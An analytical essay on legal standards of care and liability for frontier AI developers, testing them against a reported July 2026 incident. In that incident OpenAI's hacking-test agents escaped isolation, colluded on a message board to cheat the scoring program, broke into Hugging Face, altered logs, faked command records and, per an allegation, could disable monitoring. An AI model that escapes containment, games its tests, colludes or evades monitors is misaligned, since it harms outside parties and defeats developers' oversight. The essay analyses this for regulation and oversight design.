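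A limit on a single virology score resembles the age limit for pilots, while a detailed schedule of tests, tools and thresholds resembles the medical tables. Complex rules are less of a problem in frontier AI than in most industries, because a dozen companies with specialist staff can follow a 200-page protocol that a small employer could not. It is harder to write rules that match the actual danger, because AI researchers know much less about which scores predict a disaster than doctors know about which heart conditions are dangerous in a pilot.

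Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, having regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The supervision is essential to fair notice because it lets regulators tell developers what a principle requires before penalising them for a breach.

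The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft bill (Ball, 2025), would rely more on the courts. It describes tort law's duty of reasonable care as better suited to a fast-changing technology than "static regulations or licensure". Ball is right that fixed rules become outdated, but an agency can revise them before anyone is hurt, whereas a court can apply reasonable care to a new danger only after someone has sued.

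### Adopting a technical standard

Hurwitz and Lu found that technical standards rarely settle a lawsuit by themselves. But if a statute makes a standard compulsory, violating it may be negligence per se.

Suppose Congress enacted the virology clause described earlier, a developer skipped the test, and a criminal used the model to start an outbreak. In a state that accepts the doctrine, the victims would establish breach by showing that the developer broke the statute without an excuse and that Congress meant the test to prevent this kind of harm. The jury would not need expert testimony on whether a careful developer would have run the test. The victims would still have to prove causation. If the model would have scored below the limit, skipping the test did not cause the outbreak, because running it would have changed nothing.

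A developer's failure to run a required virology test would not help the victim of a ransomware attack prove negligence per se. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), waves washed a farmer's sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. The farmer lost his claim because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on board. A legislature that wants negligence per se to cover several dangers has to write a duty for each.

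The legal effect of breaking a rule also depends on who issued it. In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty can establish negligence, but breaking an agency's regulation is only evidence of it. This is a problem for AI because agencies are the most able to keep technical rules current. A legislature can avoid it by stating in the statute that breaking the agency's testing rules establishes breach.

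If an outdated standard requires too little, the developer bears most of the risk in a tort suit, because a jury could still find that a careful developer would have noticed a danger the standard did not cover. The state, however, could not fine the developer under the standard if the developer had complied with it.

The standard may also require something that has become useless or even harmful. Negligence law already addresses this problem. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car hit a brother and sister who were walking along a New York highway. A statute told pedestrians to use the other side, but they had chosen theirs because it had much less traffic. The state's highest court held that breaking the statute did not make them negligent if following it would have put them in greater danger. A developer could use the same excuse if an old testing rule required it to connect an agent to the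 internet without modern controls. But the excuse covers only the damages claim, and the developer would find out only after an accident whether it applied.

American administrative law makes this problem worse. When a federal agency incorporates a private standard into its regulations, it adopts one edition, and later editions have no effect until the agency amends the regulation. OSHA adopted many industry standards in the early 1970s and was still enforcing some of them decades later, but it does not penalise an employer for following a newer edition that protects workers at least as well. An AI regulator should have the same policy, although it would need a way to judge whether a new test protects people as well as the old one.

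The European Union makes its standards optional. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, European standards bodies write technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's official journal. A developer that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A developer that uses other methods must show that they meet the Act's requirements. Until a suitable standard exists, developers of general-purpose models may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, but following the Code does not give them the formal presumption.

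Article 40 gives a cautious developer a definite route to compliance without forbidding a better one. If a standard becomes outdated, the public bears the risk until the Commission withdraws or restricts the reference to it. The developer then loses the presumption of conformity but has not necessarily broken the law. That presumption does not bind victims who sue for compensation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and other products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm the victim suffered. The defendant can rebut this presumption of defectiveness.

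Lawmakers would remove most of the vagueness by adopting a fixed test with a numerical limit, but nearly all of it would remain if they adopted NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

### Safe harbours for those who comply

Unlike a compulsory standard, a safe harbour does not punish companies that ignore it. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 offers one to businesses whose customers sue them after a data breach for failing to take reasonable security measures. A business has a complete defence to that claim if it can prove that it had a written security programme, followed it, and "reasonably" conformed to a listed framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the Center for Internet Security's controls. The defence applies even if a customer's expert identifies a sensible extra safeguard.

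The injured person therefore bears the risk that the framework is out of date. When someone revises a listed framework, Ohio gives businesses a year to catch up. A year is reasonable for passwords and firewalls but too long for frontier models, because the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment et al., 2026). An AI safe harbour would need a grace period of weeks, or would have to expire as soon as models saturated the test behind it.

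The word "reasonably" also leaves Ohio's law somewhat vague. Like the two imaginary experts in *LabMD*, two security experts could disagree about whether a programme reasonably conforms to a framework. Their dispute would be narrower, though, because both would be discussing a published list of safeguards. The legislature could have removed more of the uncertainty by naming the safeguards that every business must have.

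To encourage testing, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a safe-harbour defence to a company that discovers its own violation through red-teaming. The law mostly concerns intentional misuse, so it offers little guidance on reasonable care, but the safe harbour partly addresses Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from looking for problems.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

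California considered a much broader safe harbour for AI in Senate Bill 813. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, has argued that juries set the standard too late and without enough expertise. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, certification would have been a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

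The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives an example of what the bill would have allowed. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer, because even gross negligence is not intentional misconduct.

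The bill would not have made the standard of care definite either. It told certifiers to check that developers exercised "heightened care" and achieved "acceptable mitigation of risk". Only the certifier's own methods would have defined these phrases, and the attorney general could approve or reject a certifier's plan but not modify it. The California Chamber of Commerce asked for objective criteria instead. The committee also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to win customers. Fathom hoped to become a certifier, so it had a stake in the outcome.

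The author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A negligence plaintiff must already present evidence of carelessness, so the presumption would have given the developer little protection once an expert had testified that the testing was poor.

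The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later version removed even the presumption. By the summer of 2026, the bill proposed a state commission to write both minimum and "advanced" safety standards for AI (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026), but that plan was later dropped too.

The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does far less. By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". No developer has to hire one, and failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself create liability. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor has audited to such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

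This returns California roughly to the original common law position, in which outside standards serve as evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider compliance with a good standard, and that victims should not lose their claims because of a bad one. Under the final law, the developer bears the risk that an audit standard is outdated, since a jury can disregard it. The law also refers to whether an audit was performed, not whether the developer passed, so courts will have to decide how much credit a developer deserves for an audit that found serious problems. Presumably the developer deserves very little unless it fixed them.

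### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a more ambitious bill in Congress on 23 July 2026, with bipartisan support (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

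The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make large developers publish and follow their own frameworks, as California does, but a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. An auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which Illinois's auditors are not required to do.

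A verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the Hand formula, which requires every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, but it demands less. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, for an expected harm of $10 million. The Hand formula would require a $1 million test that halved the risk, because the test would prevent $5 million of expected harm. Under the bill's definition, the model is already acceptable without the test, because its expected benefits are 10,000 times its expected harm. Congress could fix this by adopting the Hand formula's rule.

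Either version would require a verifier to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The verifier, rather than a jury, would have to apply a vague standard, but this is still better for the developer because the verifier gives its opinion in advance. The verifier must also submit its benchmarks and methods to the government before getting a licence. It reports at least every six months, and the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended fixes. The verifier then has another week to state whether that response is adequate.

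The bill also avoids fining developers for misjudging the standard. Its penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to breaches of definite duties, such as not hiring a verifier, refusing it access, missing a reporting deadline or misleading the government about the results. The bill does not itself require developers to follow the verifier's recommendations, but it lets the department write rules about when corrective action is compulsory.

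More serious penalties follow only from a specific order. If the commerce secretary finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary may suspend its development or use. The order must describe the dangerous conduct "with reasonable particularity" and give the criteria for lifting it. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and wilfully breaking it could lead to up to ten years in prison. This is close to the sequence that *LabMD* suggests, in which a company learns exactly what it must do before it risks a heavy penalty. Anthropic would have had more information in June 2026 if these requirements had bound the government.

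The verifier's report could be the most important document in a negligence suit. A developer that ignored a safeguard the verifier had recommended would have had the kind of actual knowledge that led SeaWorld to lose its case. A favourable report would help the developer but would not make it immune from liability, because the bill contains no safe harbour for developers. The bill would override state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but it would preserve generally applicable state laws, which should include ordinary negligence.

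The developer therefore keeps most of the risk that a verifier's methods are out of date. The verifier risks its licence, which the department must revoke if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The department must also revoke the licence if a model the verifier approved turns out not to meet the standard. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. That gives verifiers a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, much as Gibson's doctors order unnecessary scans. This might improve public safety, but a long list of recommendations would make it harder for a developer to tell which ones the law requires.

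The verifier would be immune from victims' lawsuits unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters can reasonably say that no firm would take the work if one bad judgement could make it liable for a billion-dollar disaster. But immunity would leave the licence as the main check on careless work.

The developer also chooses and pays its verifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this arrangement in an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.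 These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Judging an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke, so false reports about AI would be harder to detect. If anything, this makes the Gujarat result more worrying. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry and lets the department order a new assessment to check an earlier one, but it does not assign verifiers or pay them centrally. Congress could add both without making the developer's duties less clear.

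Another reason to give a public official the final decision is constitutional. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable to a similar challenge because its verifiers only assess and recommend, while the secretary issues the orders.

### The White House accord

The federal government has meanwhile tried to get similar commitments without a statute. At the end of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a four-point accord with President Trump on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

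On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies' boards are due to carry out reviews in January.

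Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". Breaking the new control standards would therefore not be negligence per se, and nobody could be fined simply for falling short of them. But a plaintiff could offer them as evidence of what six leading developers accepted as a minimum. The standards could do more to identify an industry custom than the companies' separate frameworks have done, provided they are specific. A requirement for only "appropriate" controls would give a jury almost no guidance.

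The companies will have hired their auditors a month before the control standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start without knowing what to measure. Two people in the audit business say the accord doesn't regulate auditors closely enough. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both people would benefit from rules that favoured established firms like theirs, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that their concern has some merit.

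If the standards become outdated, the public bears the risk, because no official has a legal duty to revise them and no company has a legal duty to follow any revision.

### Paying for harm regardless of care

The strongest alternative to all of these devices is to hold developers liable for the harm they cause, whether or not they were careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes treating advanced AI like dynamite. Blasting can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when the crew takes every precaution, so the law makes the blaster pay for the damage however careful it was. Porcaro argues that AI safeguards are also bound to be imperfect. Under this rule, juries would no longer need to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care required.

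This has an advantage when the developer knows more than the court. In the earlier Hand formula example, a $1 million round of tests might prevent a $10 billion disaster. A developer that would have to pay for the whole disaster should run the tests if it thinks they would reduce its probability by more than 1 in 10,000. It would use its own best estimate, which it could update as soon as it saw a worrying result. There would be no written standard to become outdated, and the developer would be liable even for harm it could have prevented only by inventing a new precaution.

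Those incentives depend on the developer being able to pay. If it has only $1 billion in assets and insurance, bankruptcy limits its loss to a tenth of the harm. The tests are then worth buying for the developer only if the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, it would rationally skip them, even though their benefit to society is twice their cost. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers also lack a record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

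Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, instead suggests that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. These damages would charge the developer for the uninsurable risk it had taken, before a disaster bankrupts it. But courts would have to estimate the same probability that makes the Hand formula hard to use, and an award far larger than the actual harm could exceed the limits in *BMW v. Gore*.

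Courts may also be reluctant to extend the doctrine. Porcaro concedes that it has traditionally covered physical harm, whereas many AI accidents would involve stolen data or money. Under the third *Restatement*, an activity qualifies only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. A court therefore still has to consider what reasonable care could achieve, although it might do so once for frontier models in general rather than in every case. The common-use requirement is also a problem for chatbots, though less so for training a frontier model or testing its ability to hack. A statute could remove these obstacles by naming the activities it covers.

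The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states, does not go as far as Porcaro's proposal. It would classify frontier models as products and make their developers liable as manufacturers, but the victim would still have to show that the model was defective. To decide this, a court would consider whether the testing was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence" and whether the developer had reasonable safety protocols. Following a regulation or an industry practice would not by itself defeat the claim. The bill therefore leaves much of the uncertainty that strict liability is supposed to remove, and gives developers no safe harbour.

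Another of its provisions is worth copying into almost any AI liability law. Developers would have to keep their test results, red-teaming records and incident reports for at least six years. If any of these were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This would stop companies from protecting themselves by keeping poor records, which they might be able to do under the workplace-safety decisions.

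Developers can fairly object that full strict liability would make them pay for all the harm their models caused, though they receive only part of the benefit and customers and the public get the rest. Some might therefore withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Farmers who clear tree stumps with explosives already work under the same rule, but a free chatbot used by millions creates benefits that its price doesn't reflect. Choi nevertheless recommended strict liability for the immediate future. It is easier to defend for a narrow activity, such as testing a model's hacking ability with a live internet connection, than for every answer a chatbot gives.

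Strict liability also works much better for compensation than for punishment. A state may fairly make a careful company pay for the damage it causes, as it does with blasting, but imprisoning an executive who took every known precaution is harder to justify, as *Colautti* suggests. So a legislature that wants to punish careless developers would still have to define carelessness.

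## Testing the candidate standards on the Hugging Face break-in

A legislature that wants to punish careless developers can test its definition of carelessness on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has published an unusually full account of what its staff saw and did, so the legislature can check what each candidate standard would have required of the staff at the time.

### What happened

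OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models included one it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left off the safeguards that its released models have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and many looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. By 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face, run code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

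METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were worried about.

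The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so most of the evidence about the company's care comes from OpenAI itself. Its technical report and blog post give these dates.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
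| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed after repairs |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved |

### The lawsuits

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks and broke its internal policies. It also alleges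 that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

An OpenAI spokesman said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

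California wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants' penalties would total $400,000. A judge could also count misleading statements, perhaps once for each person who received them, which could make the total far larger. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a company that knows its conduct is illegal may still be unable to estimate the penalty.

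Four nonprofits had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same statute on 12 November. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they asked a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the break-in and warnings by the companies' executives, such as the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Those warnings are weak evidence that any particular test was unsafe. The alert of 27 June is much better evidence, and using it against a company doesn't discourage executives from speaking frankly about risk.

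All these claims remain allegations. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling in the nonprofits' case as of 13 November, and no reports of a ruling in California's case had appeared by early December.

Neither suit includes a negligence claim. Florida's suit against OpenAI does, but it concerns ChatGPT, and Florida filed it on 1 June, before the break-in (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In California a judge, not a jury, decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law. The judge will still have to apply open-ended words like "unfair" and "unreasonable", so the question of notice is much the same.

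### Four standards on one set of facts

If any one of four standards had been law in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could hardly have used a lack of fair notice as a defence against a suit for damages by Hugging Face, because courts have almost never accepted that defence in suits for compensation. The table shows how plausible the defence would be under each standard if the state wanted to punish OpenAI.

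| Standard | Civil penalty | Criminal charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Weak, because of the warnings in June and July | Plausible if carelessness were enough, weaker if the charge were recklessness |
| Industry custom | Plausible | Strong |
| OpenAI's published framework | Weak for a precise promise, plausible for a vague one | The same, but a court would expect more precision |
| A specific rule on tests | Very weak | Weak, if the accused must have known of the alert |

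### Reasonable care

No court had decided how closely a developer must watch a hacking test, so OpenAI couldn't have looked up the answer. But by 5 July its staff had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service. To hold OpenAI negligent, a court would have to find that a careful developer who knew this would have paused the tests for longer or watched them more closely, and that doing so would have prevented the attack.

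The Hand formula is easier to apply here than to most feared AI disasters. OpenAI already had a program that read its models' written reasoning and raised alarms. It used the program on most of its internal coding work but not on these tests. Suppose that extending it to them would have cost $1 million and that another escape would cost outsiders $10 million. Under the formula, the extension would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of an escape by more than 10 percentage points. A court could easily believe it would have done so, since the agents had already escaped their limits twice in six weeks.

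OpenAI has helped plaintiffs considerably on causation by estimating that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But that estimate is for its current system, which it improved after studying the incident, so the version available in early July might have done worse. Not running the tests would have been more likely to prevent the breach.

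OpenAI can reply that, before it resumed testing, it repaired the weaknesses it had found, and that the agents then used a different flaw that nobody knew about. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how the agents would get out. The repairs fixed particular flaws but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones. California's phrase "entirely foreseeable" seems exaggerated for early May but about right for 7 July.

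OpenAI seems undecided on how much to concede. It wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day it wrote that they "could have". Plaintiffs will prefer the blog post's wording, which concedes more. Evidence rules generally stop them from using OpenAI's later improvements to prove that its earlier precautions were careless.

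A notice defence against a civil penalty would probably fail, as it did in *Wyndham*, because OpenAI, like Wyndham, had received earlier warnings. A criminal charge based on carelessness alone would be much more doubtful, because OpenAI had no guidance on how long a careful company would wait before resuming.

If the charge were recklessness, OpenAI would have a weaker complaint about notice but a better defence on the facts. The on-call staff who looked at the June alert decided the run didn't need to stop, which may have been bad judgement rather than a conscious decision to ignore a serious risk. OpenAI also says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. Courts in civil cases usually treat what employees learn at work as known to the company, but in criminal cases they disagree about whether a prosecutor can combine what several employees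 knew separately into one guilty state of mind.

### Industry custom

The spokesman's reply would help OpenAI most under a custom standard, and some evidence supports the reply. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The nonprofits also cite incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

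But showing that developers had the same problem doesn't show that they took the same precaution, which a custom requires. A court would need to know how many developers monitored their hacking tests in July 2026, how many let the tests reach other systems, and what they did after an alert. OpenAI knew its own practice but could have learned little about its rivals' from what they published. It did follow the usual practice of removing safeguards before testing a model's hacking ability, as developers ordinarily do.

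If most developers left such tests unmonitored, OpenAI would probably win under the rule that courts traditionally applied to doctors. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could still decide that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt a precaution it already had.

If a statute fined developers for departing from custom, OpenAI would have a reasonable defence that it lacked fair notice of what the law required, much like the Oklahoma contractor's complaint about the "current rate" of wages. The defence would be stronger if the penalty were prison. It would fail only if nearly every developer took some obvious precaution that OpenAI omitted, and the published evidence doesn't show that.

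### OpenAI's own framework

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, so OpenAI already had a legal duty to follow its published framework. To find a breach, a court would need to identify a commitment in the version in force in July and an act that broke it. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its "internal policies", but SB 53 penalises breaches of the published framework, not of every internal rule. Like the safety manual in *Echo Powerline*, an internal policy can still show that a company knew what to do.

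The break-in also probably falls outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it was likely too small to meet the thresholds for casualties or damage. A developer whose framework covered only catastrophic risks might therefore have promised nothing about an attack of this size.

It is also unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the agents' behaviour as deception. The agents tried to alter logs and faked the record of some of their commands. However, METR and Redwood found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and the faked commands they saw were easy to notice. OpenAI and the state could each make a reasonable case about whether the legislature meant this kind of deception.

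California may do better with its claim that OpenAI misled the public. The complaint alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests. A judge can compare that promise with what OpenAI did, without first deciding how much oversight would have been reasonable. The state would cite the missing monitor, while OpenAI would argue that its security alerts were a form of oversight. The state also says that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control, but the gap proves concealment only if both figures are based on the same definition of losing control.

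Whether OpenAI had a good notice defence would depend on how precisely it had worded the promise.

### A rule on containing and monitoring tests

After the break-in OpenAI adopted rules of its own that a legislature could borrow. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where models at or above a stated level of capability can use tools. When the most severe alerts sound, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A statutory version might read:

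> While a developer tests a covered model's ability to attack computer systems, a separate program that the model cannot alter shall read all of the model's actions and written reasoning. If that program or an employee reports that the model has acted on a computer outside the test, the developer shall stop the test within 30 minutes unless it has established that the report is false. The developer shall not restart the test until a senior employee who does not work on it has signed a record of the cause and the repair.

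OpenAI would have known from the first day of testing that it was breaking this rule, because it had not switched on the monitor. A court could establish from the logs alone that the monitor was off. In a state that accepts negligence per se, Hugging Face could use the violation to prove breach, since the rule exists to protect outsiders from such attacks.

The alert of 27 June exposes a gap in the wording. Responders traced it to real activity by the agents, so OpenAI could not have called it a false alarm. But the agents were still inside the company's research network, using a service OpenAI had provided for the test, so OpenAI could argue that the agents had not acted "outside the test". The standard should require the developer to list, before the test starts, each computer the model may use and for what purpose. Any other use would then require a stop.

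Someone could plausibly have written this rule before the break-in, because isolation, monitoring and emergency stops were familiar precautions and OpenAI already had the monitor. Few people would have thought to prohibit message boards between agents, but a rule about what the model may access also works against methods that the drafter has not imagined.

The rule might still fail to prevent harm. Boone reports California's allegation that OpenAI itself said in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did that during a test, the developer would unknowingly have broken the requirement for a tamper-proof monitor. A fine might be fair in that case, but a criminal charge would not be.

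A criminal version should therefore apply only to someone who knew of a report, had authority to stop the test, and let it continue without establishing that the report was false. That person could hardly claim surprise. The legislature should also consider who is likely to meet these conditions. On 27 June, it would have been the staff on call, not the executives who decided how many people and monitors to provide.

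### What an injunction would have to say

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop its alleged unlawful practices and remove the public nuisance. An order in those words would not specify what OpenAI had to do, which is the defect the court found in *LabMD*.

The nonprofits' proposed freeze is less definite than it sounds, because "new model" could mean a new training run, an update to an existing model or a change to its tools. According to Bot Mutiny, the practices they want declared unlawful include developing artificial general intelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Experts disagree about when a system reaches general intelligence, and a developer may not discover that a system can escape until it does. A judge could instead prohibit any training run that uses more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. OpenAI would know exactly what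 that prohibited, but the judge would have to explain why a fault in one company's testing justified stopping all large training runs at five companies.

In September, Florida asked a judge for something in between, an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. The order would need to specify who the overseer is, what they may inspect, and whether OpenAI must follow their advice.

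For the Hugging Face break-in, an enforceable order could be quite short:

> OpenAI shall not test the hacking ability of any model listed in Schedule E unless the monitor described in Schedule F is reading every run. If a model uses a computer that is not on the list filed for that test, OpenAI shall stop every run of the test within 30 minutes of the first alert. It shall not restart the test until the court-appointed expert confirms in writing that the repair works. Either party may ask the court to update the schedules. This order lasts for three years.

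If the state later accused OpenAI of contempt, the judge would look at the alert, the time the runs stopped and the expert's letter. The expert makes the only difficult judgement, whether the repair works, before the test restarts.

An order this narrow would not cover other dangers, such as an agent that escapes during ordinary training. The judge could extend it to training if the state proved that similar escapes had happened there, as OpenAI's own account of May suggests. OpenAI might object that it already follows most of these rules voluntarily, and a judge should give that some weight when deciding whether an order is necessary. But a company can drop a voluntary rule when it becomes expensive, whereas it would need the court's permission to change the order.
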